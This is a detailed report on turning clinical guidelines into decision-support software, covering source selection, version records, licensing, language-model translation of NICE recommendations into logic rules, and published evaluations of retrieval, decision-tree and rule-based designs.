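The display should therefore appear only when the two sources would lead to different care for the child in the room. Nine recommendations did not change in January. The entry for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infection, moved from "all children" to "certain high-risk groups" but still covers the same infants. Software that compared category names would report a false conflict, and a doctor who saw a few of these might stop reading the real ones. If an encoder left out the words about availability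 in the president's plan for separate measles injections, children would be left waiting for a product that nobody sells.

For most hospitals, the best arrangement is a single default source, a short notice when another major authority disagrees about the patient at hand, and a separate line on insurance and legal limits. The hospital's clinical leaders should choose the default and sign it, because this is a medical decision that would be hidden in a settings file if the software supplier made it, and that no person would have made if it were left to the language model. KFF found that states are increasingly separating their vaccine policies from federal advice, so a company that sells across the United States may need different defaults in different states.

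### The case for and against ministerial control

Ministries have a good argument for insisting on one source. Patients with the same illness should not receive different treatment because their hospitals bought different software. A single source also gives doctors one place to report an error, and a correction reaches everyone. If twenty suppliers each choose and interpret their own sources, no public body can say what advice the country's doctors are getting.

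But a bad decision reaches everyone just as efficiently. When the acting director signed the January schedule, paediatricians could read it, disagree and carry on as before. If their record systems had taken recommendations automatically from a federal feed, the prompts on their screens could have changed the same day. The court suspended the schedule ten weeks later, by which time many infants would have passed the age for their first rotavirus dose.

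A central authority can also do harm when it stops issuing recommendations. The committee did this when its appointments were suspended, leaving even newly approved vaccines without recommendations. UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US* reports that former members said the committee's absence had complicated the response to a measles outbreak, because a working committee could have considered earlier second doses in affected areas. One of them also said that new recommendations usually take 12 to 18 months, so a working committee might not have acted in time.

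American law already contained safeguards, such as the requirements for a balanced committee and a reasoned decision, but judges could enforce them only after the damage had begun. A ministry that wants central control could build similar conditions into the system:

- The system accepts a new recommendation only with a published evidence summary and a record of the expert committee's vote. The January schedule would have failed this check.
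- A waiting period separates publication from use, with an exception for urgent safety withdrawals.
- A hospital's clinical leaders can keep the previous edition for a stated reason, which they publish.
- Doctors can see when a major professional society formally disagrees.

These conditions weaken uniformity a little, since two hospitals may briefly give different advice, but that seems acceptable in return for some protection against a nationwide error. The third condition is the riskiest because a hospital could use it to delay changes merely because they are expensive, so the ministry should be able to challenge the hospital's reason.

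### Permission to reuse the text

Public guidelines are not always free to copy. NICE has for years allowed free reuse within the United Kingdom under its UK Open Content Licence, but has required a separate licence, usually for a fee, for use abroad. A company selling the same product abroad therefore cannot rely on a British hospital's right to quote NICE. The developer should get NICE's written agreement to the specific use, because NICE can change its terms and an AI product may use the text in ways that an ordinary publisher would not.

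WHO publishes most of its guidelines under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 3.0 IGO. Anyone may copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit WHO, do not imply that WHO endorses the result, and release any adaptation under the same or an equivalent licence. A health ministry can usually work within those limits. A company that charges for its software needs separate permission, and even a free project should expect to publish its encoded version.

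The permission should list each thing the developer plans to do with the text: store it and show passages to doctors, rewrite it as rules, or train a model on it. Training is the hardest to reverse. If the owner ends the licence, the developer can delete passages from a retrieval collection in an afternoon, but can't remove one guideline from a trained model.

Copyright can also distort the choice of source. Works of the US federal government are not under copyright in the United States, but the academy holds the rights to its own publications. A developer short of money might load the federal schedule only because it costs nothing, and the hospital that bought the product would never learn why it gave the advice it did.

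### The source record

Every recommendation in the system should include a record of where it came from, in fields that ordinary software can check. An example is the rotavirus recommendation in the federal schedule as of November 2026.

| Field | What it holds | Rotavirus example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The body that approved the text and can withdraw it | CDC |
| Version | The edition, with a link to the exact passage | Childhood schedule, May 2025 version |
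| Date | When the owner published it and when it took effect | Published in 2025; in effect again from 16 March 2026 |
| Strength | The owner's own wording or grade | Recommended for all infants without a medical reason to avoid it |
| Territory | Where it applies | United States, subject to state policy |
| Expiry | The date or event that requires a new check | Next committee vote or court ruling |
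| Status | In force, suspended, withdrawn or draft | In force by court order |

Builders often leave out a guideline's status, such as whether it is in force or suspended, and the vaccine dispute shows why they need it. The suspended January schedule is newer than the one in force, so software that selected the latest edition would choose the wrong text.

If a guideline's owner sets no expiry date, the hospital must decide when it expires. German guidelines have an expiry date, normally no more than five years after completion, but many others stay on a website until somebody replaces them. A local antibiotic rule should expire much sooner, perhaps after a year, because it depends on laboratory results that change. Its record should also name the national recommendation it overrides, so that someone reviews the local exception when the national text changes.

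## Turning guideline text into rules

Once a hospital has chosen its source and recorded which version is in force, someone has to rewrite the guideline's sentences as rules. Gupta and colleagues, at Imperial College London, had Claude Opus 4.5 do most of this work and asked clinicians to check the result. They converted the diagnosis and staging recommendations in NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines, along with related parts of its suspected-cancer guideline. Opus 4.5 was the most capable model available to them, but newer models have since overtaken it. They also published their prompts, rules and results for each test patient, so outsiders can check much of the work.

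### Three steps and a notation

The conversion has three steps, each with its own prompt. First, the model lists the clinical terms in the guideline and sorts them into eleven categories, such as symptoms, imaging and genetic disease. The categories roughly follow SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for health records. The prompt requires the model to keep the guideline's exact wording. From the CT recommendation, the model would list "weight loss", "back pain", "CT", "60" and "urgent".

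In the second step, the model defines relations between these terms. `have(S)` means that the patient has symptom S, and `offer(I)` means that the doctor should offer imaging test I. A relation can hold more than one term, and the number of terms limits what it can record. For example, `consider("CT", "urgent")` records the urgency of the scan, which `consider("CT")` has no place for.

The model then combines terms and relations into rules, using a logic language called Answer Set Programming (ASP). One of the simplest is:

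```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :-
    have("pancreatic abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").
```

The conclusion comes first, the symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The rule means that patients with an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice should be offered this type of CT scan.

Some recommendations allow more than one option. In NICE's *Recommendations* on pancreatic cancer, the next step after an unclear scan is a PET/CT scan, an ultrasound examination from inside the gut with tissue sampling, or both. The rule lists the two tests in braces, with a 1 before the braces and a 2 after them to require at least one test and allow at most two. The rule executor can then find three acceptable plans. Displaying only the first would remove a choice that NICE left to the doctor and patient.

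For "do not offer", the model writes a rule that has no conclusion and lists conditions that must never occur together. If one rule requires a test and another prohibits it for the same patient, no plan can satisfy both, and the executor returns nothing. The software has to report this as a conflict, because a doctor could take an empty screen to mean that the patient needs no further care.

Working in steps lets people correct intermediate results. An expert who notices a missing term after the first step can add it once instead of repairing every rule that needs it.

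### The CT recommendation, phrase by phrase

The recommendation on urgent CT scans for people aged 60 and over became the rule below. The notes after the percent signs explain each line and have no effect on the program.

```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-        % consider an urgent CT if the patient
    age(X), X >= 60,               % is 60 or over,
    have("weight loss"),           % has lost weight,
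    1 { have("diarrhoea"); have("back pain");   % and has one or more of these
        have("abdominal pain"); have("nausea");
        have("vomiting"); have("constipation");
        have("new-onset diabetes") } 7.
```

A 60-year-old with weight loss and back pain meets these conditions, but a 59-year-old with the same symptoms does not.

Reviewers saw NICE's sentence, the rule and a version of the rule in restricted English. The English version gives the conditions as "age >= 60 and have("weight loss") and at least 1 and at most 7 of" the listed features, followed by the action. The wording is clumsy, but it follows the rule piece by piece, so it is useful for checking. A language model asked for a smoother paraphrase might hide a mistake in the rule by correcting it in the paraphrase, so ordinary software should generate the version that reviewers read.

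The current text of the recommendation, in NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), which NICE last updated in April 2026, contains more than the rule does.

| NICE's words | In the rule | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" | `consider` | The rule keeps the strength of the recommendation |
| "urgent" | `"urgent"` | NICE's glossary defines this as within two weeks; the rule has no time limit |
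| "direct access" | Missing | The family doctor's practice stays responsible for acting on the result |
| Ultrasound "if CT is not available" | Missing | This needs a second rule |
| "to assess for pancreatic cancer" | Missing | The doctor needs the reason for the scan |
| "aged 60 and over" | `X >= 60` | Correct; `X > 60` would exclude patients aged exactly 60 |
| "weight loss" | `have("weight loss")` | NICE gives no amount or period here |
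| "any of the following" | `1 { … } 7` | Correct |
| "new-onset diabetes" | One fixed term | NICE does not define "new-onset" |

The three missing items are also absent from the NICE sentence that Gupta and colleagues print beside the rule. If the reviewers worked from that shortened sentence, they could not have noticed the omissions. Reviewers need the full published text and its glossary, especially because NICE sometimes moves details between them. For example, the version of this recommendation in the study's prompt still had the two-week limit in the sentence itself.

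The example also makes the method look better than it is, because this recommendation was one of six solved examples in the prompt. The solved example departed from NICE's text in two places, `X > 60` and "unexplained" weight loss, but the generated rule got both right, so the model did not simply copy the answer. In NICE's glossary, "unexplained" means that the initial assessment has not led to a diagnosis, so adding the word would exclude a patient whose doctor had attributed the weight loss to an overactive thyroid. Solved examples influence every rule the model generates from the prompt, so they need the same review as the rules.

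### What the clinicians found

After an introduction to the notation, three clinicians independently put each translation into one of five categories: correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or not translated. The three-step method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Gupta and colleagues also had the model write rules in a single step from the same solved examples, which gave 42 and 59. When they removed the examples, the model did not produce a program that ran.

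For lung cancer, the three-step method scored 54.8 per cent and the one-step method 58.2 per cent. Gupta and colleagues call this score "overall accuracy" but do not define it. It appears to be the share of translations that a reviewer rated completely correct, averaged over the three reviewers. If so, nearly half the lung cancer translations had something wrong or missing. Every rule was still valid code, so running without errors does not show that a program represents the guideline correctly.

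The gap between the two methods is too small to mean much. If they were equally good, the one-step method would still lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.25). The calculation also uses only three reviewers' averages for one guideline. The three-step method did leave fewer recommendations untranslated, which Gupta and colleagues consider an advantage because a partly wrong rule is easier to repair than a missing one. That is true only if a reviewer notices the fault. Missing rules can be found with a simple count, but the system may give advice based on a partly wrong rule without anyone noticing the error.

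The abstract is more positive than these results. It describes "strong alignment" between guidelines and rules, with the majority of recommendations translated correctly. For lung cancer that majority is a little over half, and the abstract omits the simpler method's slightly higher score. The pancreatic translations were better, but all the solved examples came from the pancreatic material. A hospital converting another guideline with these prompts should therefore expect results closer to those for lung cancer.

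The reviewers mostly agreed with one another. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 85 per cent of rules when chance alone would give 50 per cent, kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. The three-step rules scored 0.716 for both pancreatic and lung cancer, and the one-step rules scored 0.730 for pancreatic and 0.857 for lung. Researchers usually regard such values as good. But reviewers who all read the same shortened sentence can agree on a wrong answer. A study can also average out disagreements that a hospital would have to settle before using the rule.

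The categories also need changing before a hospital adopts them. "Missing key information" covered translations that were incomplete but "still clinically effective". Many omissions would fit that description, but omitting the word "urgent" could delay a cancer diagnosis. Reviewers should record the error in a rule separately from its possible effect on a patient.

### Twenty test patients

Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions that oncologists had written from real cases. The language model turned each description into patient facts, and a rule executor called Clingo applied the rules. Clinicians had already validated a list of the rules that should apply to each patient.

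Across all 20 patients, 77 rules should have applied. The system applied 59 of them, missed 18 and added 7 that did not belong. Precision, the share of applied rules that were correct, was 59 out of 66, or 0.894. Recall, the share of expected rules that the system applied, was 59 out of 77, or 0.766. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.825.

The system missed almost a quarter of the advice that applied, though it seldom gave advice that didn't. The abstract reports only the F1 score, which doesn't show this difference. In cancer diagnosis, omissions are often more dangerous than unnecessary suggestions, since a doctor can reject a suggestion but may never think of one the system leaves out.

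Even this recall overstates the system's performance, because one rule counted as a success for every patient. That rule advises against using endoscopic ultrasound to look for cancer in people with hereditary pancreatitis. Without it, the system found 39 of 57 expected rules, or 68 per cent.

The misses also cluster around the test needed when a diagnosis is still unclear after a CT scan. The system missed this step for all seven patients with an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice who needed it, and missed the equivalent step for the one patient with jaundice who needed it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors on the test patients to missing or superfluous patient facts, not faulty rules. Inconsistent naming may have contributed. The prompt's solved example for this step lists the finding as "unclear diagnosis" but writes "diagnosis unclear" in the rule, and a rule executor treats those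 as unrelated terms.

Four of the seven unwanted recommendations seem to have been the ultrasound scan that NICE advises when CT is unavailable. The system suggested ultrasound every time it suggested CT. In the solved example, the rule recommends ultrasound unless the facts state that CT is available, and a description of a patient is unlikely to mention the hospital's scanners. Another of the seven may be due to a typing error in the answer key, where "1.10" seems to stand for recommendation 1.1.10. The system applied 1.1.10, so the scoring counted one missed recommendation and one unwanted one.

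The 20 test patients triggered only about 64 per cent of the rules, so the rest were not tested. The lung cancer rules had no test patients.

### Errors and how reviewers can find them

The most common fault was dropping qualifiers. The model left out "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed "surveillance" rather than "pancreatic cancer surveillance", usually because it had defined a relation with room for only one term. A reviewer can mark every adjective, number, time limit and purpose in the guideline sentence and check that each one appears in the rule. The verb also needs checking. NICE warns that "consider" does not necessarily indicate strength in its recommendations labelled 2005, so the encoder should look at the label before recording a grade.

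The model also lost the order of steps. NICE advises a CT scan for people with obstructive jaundice and suspected pancreatic cancer before doctors drain the bile duct, partly because a stent left in the duct can make the tumour harder to see. The model repeatedly failed to treat drainage as a separate action, so the rule could not place the scan before it. Reviewers should look out for words such as "before", "after" and "still", and can then test the rule on a patient who has had the steps in the wrong order. If the rule gives the same advice whether or not the duct has already been drained, it has lost the sequence.

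Some guideline sentences aren't about individual patients. For example, the lung cancer guideline states that every cancer alliance, a regional NHS partnership, should have rapid access to PET-CT scanning, and the model correctly produced no rule for it. Other advice concerns a patient but can't be computed, such as addressing someone's worries about inherited risk. A useful recommendation could be left out along with these. Reviewers can prevent this by listing every numbered recommendation with either its rule or the reason it has none. Advice for the doctor that can't become a rule should still appear on screen as text.

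Invented detail was rare. The reviewers found one case in the pancreatic rules, where the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT" although NICE had asked only for a CT. The longer term appeared often in nearby text, and it refers to a specialised scan that a family doctor may be unable to order. Software can flag any term in a rule that isn't in the source sentence, so that a person can check whether it belongs. One of the solved examples in the study's own prompt would have failed this check, because it quotes a shortened sentence that names two genes, then gives a rule with four. All four are in NICE's full text, but the example still teaches the model to add details that are missing from the sentence it is given.

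A rule that contains the right number but applies it wrongly would pass that check. The simplest way to catch this error is to run the rule on patients just below, at and just above each limit, which for the CT rule means patients aged 59, 60 and 61.

Human encoders make such mistakes too. In the NICE computable guidance project, Scott and colleagues published an extract of their type 2 diabetes decision table that gives one HbA1c threshold in millimoles per litre, a unit for blood glucose. A doctor would probably notice the error, but software could compare the threshold with a result from the wrong test or never find a matching result.

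### Fidelity, traceability and consistency

Scott and colleagues add a third criterion, consistency, to fidelity and traceability. Consistency means that a supplier encodes every topic by the same method, and that its logic agrees safely with that of other products based on the same guideline. They did not measure how well existing products meet the three criteria.

The Imperial study gives some idea of how to measure fidelity, traceability and consistency. The clinicians' ratings tested fidelity. Each rule kept its recommendation number, so it can be traced to a sentence, although the sentence's wording can change between editions. The study only partly tested consistency, by using the same prompts on a second guideline, where the translations were worse.

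A stricter test of consistency would convert the same guideline several times, or have two suppliers convert it separately, then run each set of rules on the same patients and check whether any patient gets different advice. The test should compare advice rather than the rules themselves, because the same condition can be written correctly in many ways. This testing matters more with language models, because they can produce different rules when run again on the same text.

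Clinicians should still review the rules one by one, because comparing two versions won't reveal mistakes that both contain. At least one reviewer should be able to read the notation, and another should know the guideline well, ideally from having served on its committee.

Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much time their method saves over hand encoding. If nearly half the rules need correction, the saving may be small.

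### Logic rules or the HL7 standards

ASP is convenient for research, but hospital record systems are not built to run it. The main alternative is HL7's clinical guidelines standard, known as CPG-on-FHIR, which HL7 released in version 2.0.0 in November 2024. It stores a guideline as linked records in the FHIR format, with the conditions usually written in HL7's Clinical Quality Language (CQL). In CQL, the conditions for the urgent CT might look like this:

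```
define "Consider urgent CT":
  AgeInYears() >= 60
    and exists ([Condition: "Weight loss"])
    and exists ([Condition: "Features of pancreatic cancer"])
```

This is easier to read than the ASP rule but shows less detail. Each quoted name refers to a "value set", a list of standard codes kept elsewhere, and the seven further features appear only in the last one. A reviewer who approved these lines without opening the lists would not know which symptoms qualify. The lists also contain clinical decisions, such as whether a code for sciatica counts as back pain. As written, the rule would accept weight loss recorded twenty years ago, so it needs a time limit that NICE does not supply.

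The HL7 format has places for information that the Imperial rules left out. Each HL7 recommendation should include an event, a condition and an action. The event specifies when the software should check the rule, for instance when a doctor saves a consultation. An ASP rule has no such trigger. Scott and colleagues had to decide on this timing for diabetes, and found that doctors were most likely to apply the guideline when starting a prescription or reviewing the patient's diabetes.

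Steps that unfold over time can go into a pathway, which HL7's *CPGPathwayDefinition* (2026) describes as a way to group strategies into a longitudinal view. The encoder still has to notice the word "before", but can then record the order in the pathway. A related format, CEOsys' *Clinical Practice Guidelines (CPG) on EBMonFHIR*, has separate coded fields for the strength of a recommendation, the certainty of its evidence, costs and patients' preferences. The Imperial rules record strength only through verbs such as "offer" and "consider", and do not record certainty.

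The HL7 route takes more work than ASP. Scott and colleagues had produced only fragments with technical standards such as CQL, and each hospital must still adapt a finished HL7 guideline to its own system. With ASP, a small team can go from text to a working test in days, and the language handles choices and prohibitions neatly.

Neither team compared the two formats on the same guideline. ASP is a reasonable choice for a prototype or for finding unclear sentences. A ministry that wants many hospitals to use its rules should publish them in the HL7 format, because suppliers already use FHIR to exchange patient data. ASP rules can be converted to HL7 later, but this second translation brings its own errors, and the reviewers' approval of the ASP version does not cover the HL7 version.

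### What to do with vague wording

Scott and colleagues sorted the terms in the diabetes guideline by how fully a computer could apply them. "Stable" diabetes can become a rule, because clinicians can define it with known HbA1c values. Abnormal haemoglobin, which can distort an HbA1c result, needs both data and a clinician's interpretation. Advice to investigate unexplained differences between glucose measurements must be left to the clinician. Software matched 98 per cent of the guideline's terms to codes in an existing medical vocabulary, but deciding what a term should mean for a patient was harder.

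The encoder should first check whether the guideline owner has already defined the word. NICE defines "urgent", "very urgent" and "unexplained" in its suspected-cancer guideline, so an encoder can link each use of these terms to its definition.

Other words are vague on purpose. NICE's definition of "persistent" leaves the exact period to the health professional, because it depends on the symptom and its severity. NICE gives a number where it wants one, as in its *Recommendations organised by site of cancer*, which include mouth ulcers that last more than three weeks and a table of blood-test thresholds for possible prostate cancer. For patients under 40 or over 79, the table has "use clinical judgement" instead of a number. Faithfully encoded software would ask the doctor whether a symptom is persistent, and would tell the doctor of an 82-year-old that no threshold applies. If the encoder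 left the older patients out, the software would show nothing for them, and the doctor might take that as reassurance.

The remaining words may be vague by accident, and the encoder will be tempted to make them precise. "Weight loss" in the CT recommendation is an example. Elsewhere in the guideline, NICE explains a different recommendation with a study of people who had lost, on average, more than 5 per cent of their body weight within six months. That figure describes the patients in one study, and NICE did not make it a condition for the scan. If the encoder copied it into the CT rule, a patient who had lost 4 per cent and had new back pain would get no prompt, although NICE's wording covers her.

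Questions like this should go back to the guideline owner, who knows what the committee intended and has the evidence to judge whether a threshold is justified. The owner's answer also applies to every product. The owner may discover a mistake in the guideline. In January 2026 NICE removed an incorrect recommendation on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

A useful query includes the exact sentence and edition, two or more possible readings, and an example of a patient who would get different advice under each. For the CT rule, the question might be whether NICE meant to include someone who has lost 4 per cent of their weight over a year. The owner can supply a threshold, confirm that it wants doctors to use their judgement, or admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

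The answer may take months, and owners will not welcome hundreds of trivial questions. Until it arrives, the safest option is usually to have the software ask the doctor. Each prompt takes a few seconds, and doctors in a busy clinic may start clicking through the prompts without reading them. If the hospital decides it needs a fixed threshold, its clinical lead should sign the interim choice, and the screen should label it as the hospital's interpretation, not NICE's.

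Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run automatic translation on its drafts to find unclear sentences before publication. While the committee is still meeting, it can clarify a term such as "weight loss" in a few minutes. Some translations will fail because of the model rather than the text, so the committee shouldn't rewrite good clinical advice merely to suit the software.

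## Choosing what makes the decision: model, retrieved text or rules

A hospital can have carefully reviewed rules and still let a language model choose the treatment. This happens when it only includes the rules as text in the model's instructions. It could instead have ordinary software apply the rules and give the model only the result to write up. The two arrangements can look identical on the doctor's screen.

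NICE advises considering an urgent CT scan for a 67-year-old with weight loss and back pain. At least six designs could produce that recommendation.

| Design | How the patient gets the recommendation | What a reviewer can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering from training | The model generates an answer from whatever it has retained about such symptoms | The answer |
| Model fine-tuned on guidelines | The same, after extra training on guideline text or cases | The answer and the training material |
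| Model with retrieved passages | Software finds NICE's sentence and the model applies it | The passages and the answer |
| Model walking a decision tree | Software puts one question at a time to the model, such as "Has the patient lost weight?", and follows the matching branch | Every question and reply |
| Several model agents conferring | Copies of a model, each instructed to act as a different specialist, discuss the case and settle on an answer | The discussion |
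| Rule executor | The model lists the patient facts, ordinary software applies the rule, and the model writes up the result | The facts, the rule and the text |

Real products mix these. Turlapov's Russian platform, for instance, has several agents moving through a tree.

### Answering from training

The newest models have extensive medical knowledge, but choosing the right part of a guideline is a separate skill. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, a cancer test resembling a specialist's board examination. It included 1,586 questions from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres that publishes its advice as decision trees. For 35.7 per cent of those questions, none of the models gave the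 correct answer.

Failures were concentrated in questions about which pathway applied, such as whether a patient with liver cancer belonged on the branch for surgery, transplant or drug treatment. Consulting a second or third model would not have helped with these. Some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys, since another language model helped to generate them.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. A typical unsafe commitment is recommending treatment when the guideline requires another test first. In 3 to 9 per cent of cases, a model's reasoning included the correct next step but its final answer was different.

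Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower collection of material. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, built a test called MEGA-CDP from 2,274 Chinese and English guidelines. They used GPT-5.2 to turn each guideline into a tree and each path through the tree into an invented patient, then gave 16 models the patient's description along with the guideline. Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model made by further training the general model Qwen3-235B, reached the right decision in 66.7 per cent of cases, compared with 75.8 per cent for Qwen3-235B itself.

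When the models had to question the patient themselves, the order reversed, and the medical model scored 35.1 per cent to the general model's 26.6. Medical training apparently made the model better at questioning but worse at using a supplied text. Baichuan's developers were not teaching it one ministry's guidelines, so a model trained on the exact guidelines it had to apply might do better, but it would need retraining whenever they changed.

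### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval keeps the guideline outside the model. Software splits each document into passages and uses a separate model to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a doctor types a question, the software converts it the same way and searches for the closest embeddings. It ranks the results and passes the top few passages to the language model, which writes an answer and cites the passages it used.

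Each step can go wrong. For example, the software may separate NICE's advice to use trimethoprim for a urinary infection from the condition that the risk of resistance is low. The advice matches a question about urinary infections well, but the condition may rank tenth and never reach the model. Similarly, if the software cuts NICE's table of prostate test thresholds in half, the lower half loses its column headings and the model has to infer what the numbers mean.

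Old editions are harder to catch because they share most of their wording with new ones. A search by meaning can't reliably tell the suspended January vaccine schedule from the one in force, for example. Before the search starts, software should use the status field in the source record to exclude everything that isn't in force. Keeping each recommendation in the same passage as its conditions, and repeating the headings in each part of a split table, prevents many of the remaining retrieval errors.

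Ive and colleagues measured how well retrieval worked on the three collections of British guidelines in their SafeLLM study. They first cleaned the text by hand, so their results are little guide to how often split tables or old editions cause problems. With plain embedding search, the retrieved passages contained 65 to 86 per cent of the words in the reference answers, depending on the search model, but only 12 to 24 per cent of the retrieved words appeared in those answers. The search output averaged at least 174 words, while the reference answers averaged under 40 in all three collections.

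In Ive and colleagues' best method for short hospital protocols, the model picks a guideline, receives its text with numbered lines and replies with line numbers. Software then prints those lines, so the doctor sees the guideline's own words, although the model can still choose the wrong lines or the wrong guideline. Ive and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a model that a hospital can run on its own machines, to answer 96 questions about acute care. Three clinicians checked the answers, rated 95.8 per cent relevant or very relevant and found no major omissions. About 6 per cent contained major unnecessary additions.

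Under a second set of instructions, the same model had to give the smallest safe set of sentences. The clinicians rated more of these answers very relevant (85.4 per cent against 69.8 per cent), but 16.7 per cent had major omissions.

The scoring also partly favoured the line-number method. For the London hospital's protocols, where the reference answers were themselves selected lines, the method recovered 94 per cent of their words. For the Somerset guidelines, where clinicians wrote the answers freely, it recovered 57 per cent. On long NICE guidelines the method printed too much text. With GPT-5-mini, it averaged 441 words for answers that needed 28. A different approach recovered more of the medical terms on these guidelines. One agent drafted an answer from memory, and a second looked for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it. A confident but wrong draft could send the second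 agent to the wrong part of the document.

In Ive and colleagues' earlier *Clean & Clear* study, seven doctors tried a line-number chatbot built on Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. In automatic tests the chatbot found every relevant line in six hospital guidelines, but on average only 43 per cent of the lines it returned were relevant, and for hot swollen joints the figure was 10 per cent. The doctors rated 84.6 per cent of answers very relevant when they asked the set questions, but only 43.8 per cent when they wrote their own questions about an invented patient.

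The doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find three answers through the hospital intranet and 34 seconds with the chatbot. The 34 seconds include only typing and the chatbot's response, so a doctor who also read the answer carefully would save less time.

In both studies the software only retrieved text, and the doctor applied it to the patient. If the model also writes "this patient should have a CT scan", the model is making the decision, although with better information than it would have without the retrieved text.

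### One question at a time

CPGPrompt divides the work more finely, using a language model to judge whether a patient meets each criterion and a decision tree to determine what follows. Deng and colleagues had a language model convert three guidelines, on headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer, into decision trees, which people then checked. To apply a tree, software sends GPT-4o a series of yes/no questions about the patient. Where the guideline requires a certain number of features, such as two of three, the software counts how many are present.

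Deng and colleagues tested this on 323 invented patients, running each case five times. Their abstract gives F1 scores of 0.85 to 1.00 for deciding whether a patient needed referral, but the lowest score in their results table is 0.90. Recall was perfect, so the system missed nobody who needed referral.

These scores are less impressive than they sound because most of the patients needed referral. All 99 patients with back pain did, so a program that referred everybody would also have scored 1.00. For headache, 98 of 128 patients needed referral, and referring everybody would have scored 0.87, compared with the system's 0.90. The published precision implies that the system referred more than two thirds of the 30 headache patients who should have stayed with their family doctor.

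Choosing the exact pathway was harder. The abstract gives F1 scores of 0.47 for headache (0.44 in the results table), 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. These differences probably depend a lot on how each guideline expresses its conditions. Prostate referral depends largely on a blood test with a numeric threshold. Headache notes contain many negatives such as "denies neurological deficits", and GPT-4o often chose referral despite them. Back pain decisions depend on time, and the model had trouble telling a first episode within 12 weeks from one that had failed to improve after several weeks of treatment. It also tended to stop too early in the tree, where the urgent conditions are.

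These scores come from favourable conditions. Another language model wrote the patient cases from the same trees that the system then used, so a mistake in a tree would appear in both and would not lower the scores. The instructions for one headache case required the note to name the diagnosis. A current model would probably handle the negatives better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but Deng and colleagues' results don't show by how much.

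### Handing the decision to rules

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs most directly. In its system, MedDEx, a language model first reads the record and fills in a fixed list of patient facts, each with a limited set of allowed values. A rule executor then calculates what it can from those facts, such as the cancer's stage, and follows the guideline's branches to one or more permitted decisions. Finally, the model writes the answer using only the part of the guideline that applies to those decisions.

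Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx and competing methods on the 7,458 test cases of MEGA-CDP and on MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions about cancer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model that all the methods used. MedAgents and MDAgents are systems in which several agents confer.

| Method | MEGA-CDP: agreement with the reference decision (%) | MedGUIDE: correct answers (%) | Model calls per MedGUIDE case | Seconds per MedGUIDE case |
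|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 83.17 | 68.77 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Retrieval | 76.00 | 51.68 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| MedAgents | 77.15 | 69.36 | 20.7 | 152.3 |
| MDAgents | 78.64 | 66.03 | 19.4 | 303.9 |
| MedDEx | 96.29 | 69.70 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

On MEGA-CDP, the rules scored 13 points higher than the model alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 18 points, from 74.31 to 92.24. The agents made about 20 calls per case and did worse than one model answering once. Discussion between agents helps when they have different information, but here every agent was the same model given the same patient's case.

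Retrieval did worst, perhaps because it replaced the full guideline with fragments. The "model alone" in this test seems to have been given the guideline rather than working from memory, because every MEGA-CDP case comes with its guideline and Lu and colleagues state that all methods had the same source knowledge. When a guideline fits into the model's input, giving the model the whole text may be safer than searching it.

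The rules made almost no difference on MedGUIDE. They can leave several answers permitted, and the small model then has to choose among them as before. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also excluded decision trees with loops or ambiguous end points, which are among the material that rules handle worst.

Lu and colleagues compiled the MEGA-CDP rules from the same trees that generated the test patients, so the rules matched the expected answers exactly. The 96 per cent score therefore measures only how well a small model can supply patient facts to a perfect set of rules. A hospital's rules will not be perfect. In the Imperial College study, clinicians found something wrong or missing in nearly half the lung cancer translations. MedDEx's rule code was written by two much more capable models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers reviewed it themselves, without independent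 clinicians.

### Real lung cancer records

A third set of tests used 1,000 real lung cancer cases from Chinese hospitals. The cases come from *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and include the stage and treatment plan that clinicians assigned. Staging has three parts: T for the size and local spread of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. A stage counts as correct only if all three parts are right.

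With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx staged 30.3 per cent of patients correctly from the Chinese records and 31.9 per cent from the English versions, compared with 2.3 and 3.4 per cent for the model alone. The rules greatly improved accuracy, but about seven in ten patients still had the wrong stage. Software can easily calculate the stage from details such as the tumour's size and which lymph nodes contain cancer, but the small models often misread the reports. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got T right for 52 per cent of patients, N for 71 per cent and M for 67 per cent, but all three for only 27 per cent.

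When Lu and colleagues removed the stage calculator, correct staging with that model fell from 26.9 to 8.1 per cent, but agreement with clinicians' treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points. Their guideline rules sort patients into nine broad scenarios, and many staging errors therefore leave the patient in the same one. A hospital could not rely on staging errors having so little effect, because an error that moves a patient from "resectable" to "advanced" changes the treatment.

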